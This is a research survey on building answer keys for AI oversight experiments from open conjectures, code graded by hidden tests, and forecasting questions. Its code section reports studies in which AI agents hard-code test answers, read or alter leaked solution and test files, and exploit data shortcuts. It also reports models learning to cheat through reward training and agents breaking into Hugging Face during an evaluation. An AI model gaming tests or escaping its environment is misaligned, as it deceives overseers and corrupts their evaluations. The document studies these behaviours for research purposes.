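Suppose a judge gives a verdict on 100 conjectures and the provers settle 40 of them by the deadline. The judge was right on 32 of the 40, which is 80 percent. If the judge was wrong about all the others, the accuracy over the whole set is 32 percent. If the judge was right about all of them, it is 92 percent. For $n$ conjectures, of which $r$ are settled and the judge is right on $c$, the accuracy $A$ over the full set satisfies

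$$\frac{c}{n} \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{c + (n - r)}{n}.$$

The width of this range equals the share of conjectures that remain unsettled, here 60 percentage points. Adding conjectures to the test narrows the range only if the provers settle a larger share.

The 80 percent figure may overstate the judge's accuracy on the whole set, because provers usually settle the easier conjectures first, as the short constructions in OpenFrontiers show. If arguments about easier conjectures are also easier to assess, the judge's accuracy on the unsettled ones would be below 80 percent.

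Settled conjectures can also be skewed towards one answer. A perfect cuboid is a box whose edges, face diagonals and long diagonal all have whole-number lengths, and nobody knows whether one exists. A single example would settle the question, while a proof that there is none would have to cover infinitely many boxes. Yao and colleagues note that for 38 of the 90 open problems in their collection, one finite object would be enough to prove one of the two answers. Among such problems, most of those that get settled may have the answer that an example can prove. A judge who always predicted that an example exists would then score well on the settled problems without assessing any of them.

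Treating every unsettled conjecture as false would make the problem worse, since a prover can fail to prove a true conjecture. An experimenter can instead check how the judge's accuracy on settled conjectures varies with the cost of settling them. If the judge was right on 90 percent of those that cost less than $10 and 70 percent of those that cost more than $50, its accuracy on the unsettled ones is probably 70 percent or lower. This is an extrapolation, but it is better than assuming that the judge's average accuracy on settled conjectures also applies to unsettled ones.

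Unsettled conjectures add less uncertainty to a comparison between two protocols, because they matter only where the verdicts differ. Suppose that in the same test the judge is right on 32 of the 40 settled conjectures with debate and on 24 with consultancy. On the 60 unsettled ones, the two protocols lead to the same verdict in 50 cases. Those 50 add nothing to the difference in accuracy, whatever the truth is. In each of the other ten, exactly one protocol is right. Debate's lead across all 100 conjectures is therefore 8 percentage points plus or minus 10, or between −2 and 18. If the experimenter didn't know where the verdicts agreed, the range would be −52 to 68. The experimenter should then use any remaining resources for proofs on the ten disputed conjectures.

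### Contamination through a model's lineage

An experimenter who needs known answers can use recently settled conjectures, such as the 40 solved problems in OpenFrontiers, and hide the solutions from the judge and the models. But this brings back the risk of contamination, which a model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) is not enough to rule out.

The usual rule is to test a model only on problems solved after its training cutoff. Yao and colleagues found a flaw in this rule while collecting 110 problems solved in 2026. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those credit OpenAI's models. If a company's unreleased model solves a problem and the company later tests another of its models on it, the second model may have inherited the solution or the training that led to it. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a model as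 having in effect seen any solution produced by the same developer's models.

Yao and colleagues therefore report a second, "clean" score for each model, which excludes problems solved by its lineage or on or before its cutoff. Of the 40 problems, 32 remain for a model with a cutoff of 30 June 2026 and no relatives among the solvers. The lineage rule removes two more for Anthropic's models, leaving 30, and 17 more for OpenAI's, leaving 15. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no published cutoff, so they used its release date in September, which leaves five.

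The closed-book results show no sign that lineage raised the scores. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of its 15 clean problems and 3 of its 25 excluded ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of its 30 clean problems and 1 of its 10 excluded ones. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect, and the excluded problems may be harder. The rule would also miss a model that one company trained on another company's outputs.

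The exclusions apply to every model in an oversight experiment. A judge that has seen the solution no longer stands in for an overseer who cannot check the answer, and if a debater has seen it, the debate tests recall as well as reasoning. With an OpenAI debater and an Anthropic judge, both with June cutoffs, only 13 of the 40 problems would remain. Human judges need a similar check, since they may have read about the Jacobian conjecture in the news.

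## Code graded by hidden tests

A hidden test suite can label a program within minutes by running it on inputs the program's author has not seen, whereas an open conjecture may never get a label. A label from tests is weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean proof, because the tests cover only some of the inputs the program might receive.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model reads the report and the code from before the developers fixed it, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch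 has not broken other features. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

If a test is sound, one failure proves that the program is wrong. Passing is only evidence that it is right. For a program that gives the wrong answer on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability of passing $n$ tests chosen at random is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests and a 5 percent chance of passing 300. If it is wrong on only 0.1 percent of inputs, it takes about 3,000 tests to lower its chance of passing to 5 percent.

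Suppose 60 percent of a model's programs are correct and each of the others is wrong on 1 percent of inputs. About 20 percent of the programs that pass 100 tests are then wrong, compared with about 3 percent of those that pass 300. A judge who correctly rejected one of these wrong programs would be marked wrong because the program had passed the tests.

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter. A function that finds the largest number in a list might fail only when the list is empty, and a random sample would almost never include an empty list. One test written for that case would expose the error. If the tests all resemble one another, three hundred of them may reveal little more than one does.

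A test suite can mislabel a program if the tests miss an error or reject correct code, or if the program exploits the grader.

### Tests that miss errors

Researchers asked GenProg, an early system for repairing programs automatically, to sort a list. It returned an empty list and passed, because the test checked only that the output was in order. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) recount this case in *EvilGenie* and report subtler ones. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to coding agents, which are AI models that can edit files and run commands. For each problem, they held back 30 percent of the tests, up to ten, and let the agent see the rest.

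One of the agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, often submitted heuristic programs, which handle many inputs without solving the general problem. For example, a program might work out the answer for small inputs and always print 0 for large ones. Most of these programs failed some tests, but three passed every visible and hidden test because the suites contained too few cases that would expose their flaws. The hidden tests were chosen at random from the same suites as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

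Hidden tests can expose more if they include situations that the visible ones leave out. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, with some cases to practise on and others hidden. On the 21 tasks where the two could be compared, scores were 18 points higher on the practice cases, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap averaged 10.6 points when both sets came from the same source and 23.8 points when the researchers deliberately made them different. In the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, but it sped up the practice programs instead.

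### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts screened for unfair tests. OpenAI later audited 138 of them, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
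|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation. | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. |
| The tests check features that the task does not mention. | 18.8% | The original developers fixed three problems in one function. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three. |
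| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The audit covered tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests, so its 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, the figure implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organization, had estimated that only 5 to 10 percent were flawed.

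Some models passed unfair tests because they remembered the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One set of hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. That fix had been public for years. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

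OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

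Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose this as the main fault, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1 percent. Frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that 80.3 percent pass rate, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Models may have passed the broken tasks because the tests were weak, or because the models guessed or remembered details the task left out.

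### Programs that exploit the grader

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a program might contain the answers to the visible tests, or an agent might change the tests so they always pass. Researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how often this happens.

In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, the three commercial agents hard-coded answers to particular tests far more often when the tests were unfair. They did so at most 2.1 percent of the time on the 145 problems with fair tests, and between 22 and 44 percent of the time on the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid outputs or contradicted the problem. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but a program without hard-coded answers could hardly pass the tests for some of them.

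Newer models show the same contrast. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 2026) ran four of them on EvilGenie and found reward hacking in at most 2 percent of attempts. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task's instructions, the same models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks.

Roth and colleagues used 89 command-line tasks for their own benchmark and imitated an accidental leak by placing the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open. Monitoring software recorded every access to those files, so the researchers did not have to infer cheating from a transcript. With no special instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened or changed the files in 34.5 percent of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9 percent, but Gemini's rose to 59.8 percent. When the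 instructions named the folder and told the agent not to read it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0 and Gemini's was 16.3 percent.

These rates are a lower bound on reward hacking, because the monitors cover only the planted files. Some recorded cases are less serious than others. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which are the tasks an experimenter needs to test oversight of very capable models.

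A shortcut can also be in the data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict values in a table. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so the agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. This raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test with new sources. Across three such tasks, AI judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2 percent without a warning against such shortcuts and 54.0 percent with one.

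The judges in that study could see the hidden scores, which supported their classifications. In the two numerical prediction tasks, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for runs classified as hacking and 0.012 for the others. An experimenter who saw only the public score would have mistaken many of these failures for successes.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can learn to cheat. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file with the test. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while a separate calculation checks the answer against the original puzzle. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it passes the test but fails the separate calculation.

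The researchers collected solutions written by o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, about 1.2 percent of which were cheats. They trained smaller models on this data, then trained them further by rewarding answers that passed the test. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3 percent of attempts, while Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated. Two of eight models trained only with these rewards also learned to cheat. Selecting training examples by whether they pass a test can therefore preserve behaviour that the test fails to catch.

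Agents may even go outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main aim seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

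A program can pass sound tests without cheating and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to maintain it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, measured this difference. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three SWE-bench projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

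They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had functional errors that the tests did not catch, such as breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the reported problem.

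Human contributors normally respond to comments on their code, but the agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond. METR says the result does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Acceptance rates are higher in records of real projects. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that developers accepted 61.4 percent of 387 AI-written changes to build files, which control how software is put together, usually as soon as the automatic checks passed. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers accepted 73.5 percent of AI-written changes meant to reorganize code without altering what it does. Many of the accepted changes introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker. These figures come from different kinds of work than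 METR's bug fixes, and developers may have accepted the changes without reviewing them closely.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests when deciding whether to approve AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had passed automatic checks. For all eight types of change, they were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human-written one without further explanation. For reorganized code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human version and 21 rated it higher. Distrust of AI-written code cannot explain METR's result, because the maintainers in that study did not know who had written the patches.

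An experimenter should ask the judge a question that the hidden tests can check, such as whether the program meets the written requirements. If the question is whether the project should accept a patch, a judge who rejects a working but unreadable one would be marked wrong because the patch passes the tests.

### Reviewers compared with tests

Human reviewers seem to agree with hidden test results more often for failures than for passes. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20 percent. This is less alarming than OpenAI's audit, but the two measure different things. OpenAI's audit looked for tests that would reject some correct patches, and such a test may still be right to reject a given patch. OpenAI also concentrated on tasks that models often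 failed.

Model reviewers did well at detecting cheating in short programs. Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 each problem and the agent's final code, but not the tests. On problems with fair tests, it caught every known case of cheating or heuristic code and raised one false alarm. The whole dataset had only 12 known cases, though, and people mostly checked solutions that a detector had already flagged, so they may have missed other cases.

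Failing a hidden test was a less reliable sign of cheating. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow and one missed an unusual case. The experimenter would have needed to read the programs to find out why they failed.

Detecting cheating is easier than deciding whether an honest program is correct. Even the stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' experiment made mistakes when they graded answers without help. Models also overestimate their own work. Cole and colleagues asked each model to read the log of its own run, predict its hidden score, and give a range that should contain the true score 80 percent of the time. The predictions were 21 points too high on average, and the ranges contained the true score in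 only 55 percent of runs.

The same predictions were useful for comparing attempts. Using the model's own predictions to choose among eight attempts achieved 41 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have. A judge that can tell which of two programs is better may therefore still be unable to tell whether either is good enough.

### Building a hidden suite

These failures suggest a procedure for experimenters who want to use code as a testbed:

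1. Write down every requirement that the tests will enforce, including function names, output formats and time limits. If several outputs are valid, write a checker that accepts all of them.
2. Have people who did not write the reference solution write the hidden tests from those requirements. The models in the experiment should take no part.
3. Give the program's author some visible tests. Make the hidden ones cover the same requirements in different situations, with both random inputs and unusual cases.
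4. Copy only the submitted program into a separate environment with no network access, and grade it there with a clean copy of the tests.
5. Try the suite on programs whose quality is known. It should reject an empty file and programs with deliberate errors, and accept correct programs that work in different ways.
6. After the experiment, audit a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures.

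Independent test authors matter because developers usually write tests to confirm one particular change. OpenAI points out that these tests can be too strict for a different solution to the same problem. Someone else working from the written requirements is less likely to require a function name that appears only in the developer's code.

Grading submissions in an isolated environment protects the grader but does not stop every exploit. Cole and colleagues graded this way, and before releasing each task they had agents try to get a high score without doing the work. They then examined all 2,912 runs and found attempted exploits in 38. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, but eight attempts that exploited weaknesses in the tasks earned some credit, which the researchers removed.

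The final audit needs both samples because each reveals a different kind of wrong label. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was suited to finding unfair tests but could not show how many wrong programs had passed on other tasks. The audit can also be the most expensive step. SWE-bench Verified needed at least six engineers per task, and they still had to judge which requirements a programmer could reasonably infer.

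### Hidden tests as an answer key

| Property | How well hidden tests meet it |
|---|---|
| Exactness | A failure is conclusive if the test is sound. A pass always leaves some doubt. |
| Coverage | Good for behaviour that a program can check. Poor for readability and ease of maintenance. |
| Speed | Usually fast. Gabor and colleagues allowed six seconds per test, though large engineering tasks take longer. |
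| Low cost | Running the tests is cheap. Writing and auditing them is not: Cole and colleagues kept 26 tasks out of about 400 that had passed automatic checks. |
| Fresh supply | Good for new problems and new inputs. Models may have seen the solutions to tasks from public projects. |
| Difficulty scale | Approximate. Experimenters can use contest difficulty, solution rates or the time that a task takes. |
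| Step-level truth | Weak. A failed test identifies an input that causes an error, but not the faulty line or the flaw in the author's reasoning. |
| Independence | Good if people write the tests and the model cannot reach them. Weaker if a related model generates them. |
| Fidelity | Partial. The tests grade behaviour, while users also want code that other people can understand and change. |

Most pass-or-fail suites cannot show that a model is better than every human programmer. Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that a developer had already solved, so a perfect score would only match what people have done, though perhaps faster. Experimenters can still use these tasks to study a judge who is weaker than the model.

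On tasks with open-ended scores, once tests have shown that a program works, the experimenter can also measure its speed, size or cost. A program that beats the best result any person has achieved is superhuman on that task, even if nobody understands how it works. Cole and colleagues use open-ended scores, from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of what is achievable. For one building-design task, a score of 100 means a concrete cost 0.37 percent below that of the best known design. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score across all tasks, at 54.6. The scores are not percentages of human ability, because some targets may be impossible and models may exceed others.

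Missed errors are a particular danger in such tasks because a program can often run faster by ignoring rare cases. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, sped up a database with shortcuts that relied on peculiarities of the practice data. A judge who saw only the database's speed on that data would have had no reason to reject the shortcuts.

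## Forecasting questions that later resolve

Unlike a hidden test suite, a forecasting question has no answer that can leak before the outcome is known. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give this as a main reason for testing AI models on forecasts, since no training data can contain next month's outcome. Neither the judge, the strong model nor the experimenter has access to the outcome when the forecast is made.

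Some answers are at least partly known before the question resolves. A company's managers may already know whether they will file to list on the stock market next month, and by mid-April much of the data behind April's average petrol price is public. Backtesting, which uses questions that have already resolved, is faster but gives no protection against answers being known in advance.

### From question to score

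The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers one that ran from January to April 2026. One question asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April. The question named the US Energy Information Administration's website as its source, and it resolved as $4.103 a gallon.

An oversight experiment could use such questions as follows:

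1. Write the question with a deadline, a named source and rules for foreseeable complications, such as a late or revised figure.
2. Record the judge's unaided probability, the strong model's probability, and the judge's probability under each oversight protocol. Collect them close together, because anyone who forecasts later has seen more news.
3. Seal the forecasts, and close the question before the outcome starts to emerge.
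4. Wait for the deadline.
5. Have someone who has not seen the forecasts resolve the question from the named source.
6. Score every forecast.

Metaculus gave its human experts three days for each question and gave the bots the last 90 minutes of that period. It hid the experts' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

Models copy market forecasts when they can. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and has shown some models the current market forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those market forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A judge who deferred to GPT-4.5 on these questions would in effect have been deferring to human traders. An experimenter can withhold the market forecast, but a model with internet access may find it anyway. It is safer to record the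 market forecast and score it alongside the other forecasts.

### Questions that do not resolve cleanly

Metaculus annulled 30 (9 percent) of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. It also dropped one of the 100 questions it had given to the human experts, because the question was too ambiguous to resolve clearly.

A question in a later Metaculus competition asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Without further definitions, people could disagree about whether a six-month pause in permits or a higher electricity tariff would count. This is the forecasting equivalent of a misformalization, because the question, as worded, may resolve in a way its readers did not expect.

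Sources disagree about how well prediction markets avoid the problem. Li, Li and Cong (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that financial settlement on the prediction market Polymarket forces precise criteria and filters out ambiguous questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction platforms are always "gaming resolution criteria". Both may be right, because traders need a definite answer to get paid, but that answer may still depend on a technicality.

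Experimenters should set the rules for annulling questions in advance and let someone who has not seen the forecasts apply them. Ambiguities often arise from events that the question's author did not foresee, and forecasters may not have foreseen them either, so annulling those questions can remove some of the worst forecasts from the record. If a resolution is disputed, experimenters can score the question both ways and report whether the comparison between protocols changes.

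Long deadlines cause a different bias. One ForecastBench question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. It could resolve as "yes" at any time, but it will normally stay open until 2030 if the answer is "no". An experimenter who scores only the questions resolved so far will therefore have too many "yes" answers. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing only questions whose deadlines fall within the experiment.

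### What one outcome can show

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score over $N$ questions is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to an event that happens and 20 percent to one that does not. The squared errors are $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ and $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

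A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent, whereas a single failed test can prove a program wrong. If an event with a forecast of 70 percent does not happen, the forecast may still have been right, because three in ten such events are expected not to happen.

A single outcome can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70 percent, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 60. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.16. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.36, so the worse forecaster wins. Over many such questions, their average scores approach 0.21 and 0.22.

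Even the perfect forecaster in this example cannot get below 0.21 on average, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without a reference point. Li and colleagues compared models with the base rate, a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. On their later questions, where about 32 percent of events happened, the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models that saw only the question, with no access to news, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Someone who knew only the base rate could therefore have achieved at least half of the models' advantage over a constant 50 percent forecast.

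Li and colleagues also split the score into three parts, using a method that Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and equals the score from always forecasting the base rate. Reliability penalizes probabilities that do not match frequencies, as when only half of the events given 70 percent happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and is unrelated to a question being resolved. An oversight experiment should report these parts separately, because an adviser might improve a judge's reliability just by making the judge more cautious, which would improve the overall score without helping the judge tell which events will happen.

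### Why a comparison takes hundreds of questions

In the example with forecasts of 70 and 60 percent, the better forecaster gains 0.07 points when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it does not. The average gain is only 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation is about 0.0917. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level (80 percent power), the experimenter needs about

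$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.0917}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 660$$

independent questions. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the forecasts. About 165 questions are enough to tell a 70 percent forecaster from a 50 percent one, but distinguishing 70 from 65 percent takes about 2,640.

Human experts answered 99 scorable questions in the spring tournament. With three tournaments of that size a year, Metaculus would need more than two years to collect 660 such questions, and the models being compared would be out of date by then.

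Correlated questions raise the number further. Ten questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in public opinion. If each group has $m$ questions and any two outcomes in it have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number increases by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the experiment needs 3.7 times as many questions, or about 2,440 instead of 660. Metaculus gives some related questions in its bot tournament less weight because their outcomes are correlated.

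The correlation can extend across a whole field. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Some experts regard these misses as one large correlated error. A test made up mostly of AI questions could then make a generally good forecaster look bad, or reward one who is merely enthusiastic about AI.

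Recruiting more forecasters or asking for more comparisons does not solve the problem. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models make 870 comparisons between projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, but these all depended on the outcomes of just 30 projects.

### How close AI has come to the best human forecasters

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are the usual proxy for the limit of human forecasting ability. ForecastBench compares them with AI systems, using 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as stock prices and counts of riots.

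In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, which suggested that they would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval of December 2025 to January 2028. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the gap was 0.017 points by January 2026. Systems from xAI and the forecasting company Cassi shared second place.

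In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked of these, Cassi's system, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise 41 percent of the time if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

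The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered none of the questions that the newest systems faced. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and plans a new round for autumn 2026. For now, the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions, using a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions. This adjustment becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer.

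On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the version described in January compared its forecasts with market prices and reconsidered any that differed greatly, which improved its score by nearly 0.01. If the July version still did this, some of its accuracy came from human traders.

Metaculus compares its human experts, called Pros, with bots directly by giving both the same questions. It combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is $100 \ln(b/h)$, where $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better.

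| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the humans did, and −1.25 means about 1 percent less. Metaculus saw no clear trend in the first four tournaments, which had too few questions to show one. The later improvement was much larger, and the Pros' remaining lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.247).

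Other comparisons from the spring results favour the humans more. Metaculus reports that the Pros' team beat the bots' team on 64 percent of the questions, though many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also scored higher than every individual bot. Just before these results, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's summary of its own earlier research, concluded that Pros were still clearly ahead. It also rejected earlier claims of parity as inconclusive, largely because they relied on backtesting.

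An AI system then won the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to the public, in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants may not be the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten goes further than either benchmark's organizers and writes that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance".

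The direct comparison with Pros is the strongest of this evidence, and it puts the best AI teams close to, but not above, the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Human performance is also improving, because leading forecasters now use AI in their research. An oversight experiment on forecasting therefore cannot yet use a clearly superhuman model. It can use models that forecast better than ordinary people, since the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd place on ForecastBench by October 2025. An experimenter could use members of the public as judges and take the labels from outcomes instead of from experts.

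### People who take advice from an AI forecaster

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to that design. Its 991 participants answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant as often as they liked. One assistant was instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

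Both groups with a stronger assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. One question had an outlier with a large effect on the results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent.

People may have benefited from the overconfident assistant because they ignored its worst advice. Or they may have followed it uncritically and still done better than the control group, because even its bad forecasts were better than theirs. These explanations have opposite implications for oversight, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The number of participants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all 991 forecast the same six outcomes. Leaving out one outcome changed the comparison between the assistants considerably.

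*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measures how far people move towards advice. If someone first predicts sales of 100 units, an adviser predicts 200 and the person's final forecast is 165, the advice has a weight of 0.65. That was the estimated weight for advice from a company's AI system, and the estimate for a human expert was 0.55. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so people may have trusted the two equally. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their initial ones. But the weight measures only reliance, and an overseer also needs to rely less on bad advice.

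Combining human and AI judgement often fails to beat the better of the two. Csaszar and colleagues compared how well models, 346 managers and three trained investors ranked 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the human evaluators' ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. No combination of people and models did better than Gemini alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as the typical finding in research on joint decisions. People can therefore benefit from an AI adviser without adding anything it lacks.

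Advice can also make a group's combined forecast less accurate while improving its members' individual forecasts. Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that many people may privately consult the same AI source. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this loss of accuracy in their groups' forecasts but found no consistent evidence of it.

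AI models have trouble judging forecasts too. In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several copies of a model researched a question independently. When another model read all their forecasts and chose a final probability, it did substantially worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when it looked for points of disagreement and ran its own searches to settle them. This suggests that a judge should be able to check disputed facts as well as weigh arguments. However, the judging model was not deliberately weaker than the forecasters, so the result does not show how a weak overseer would do.

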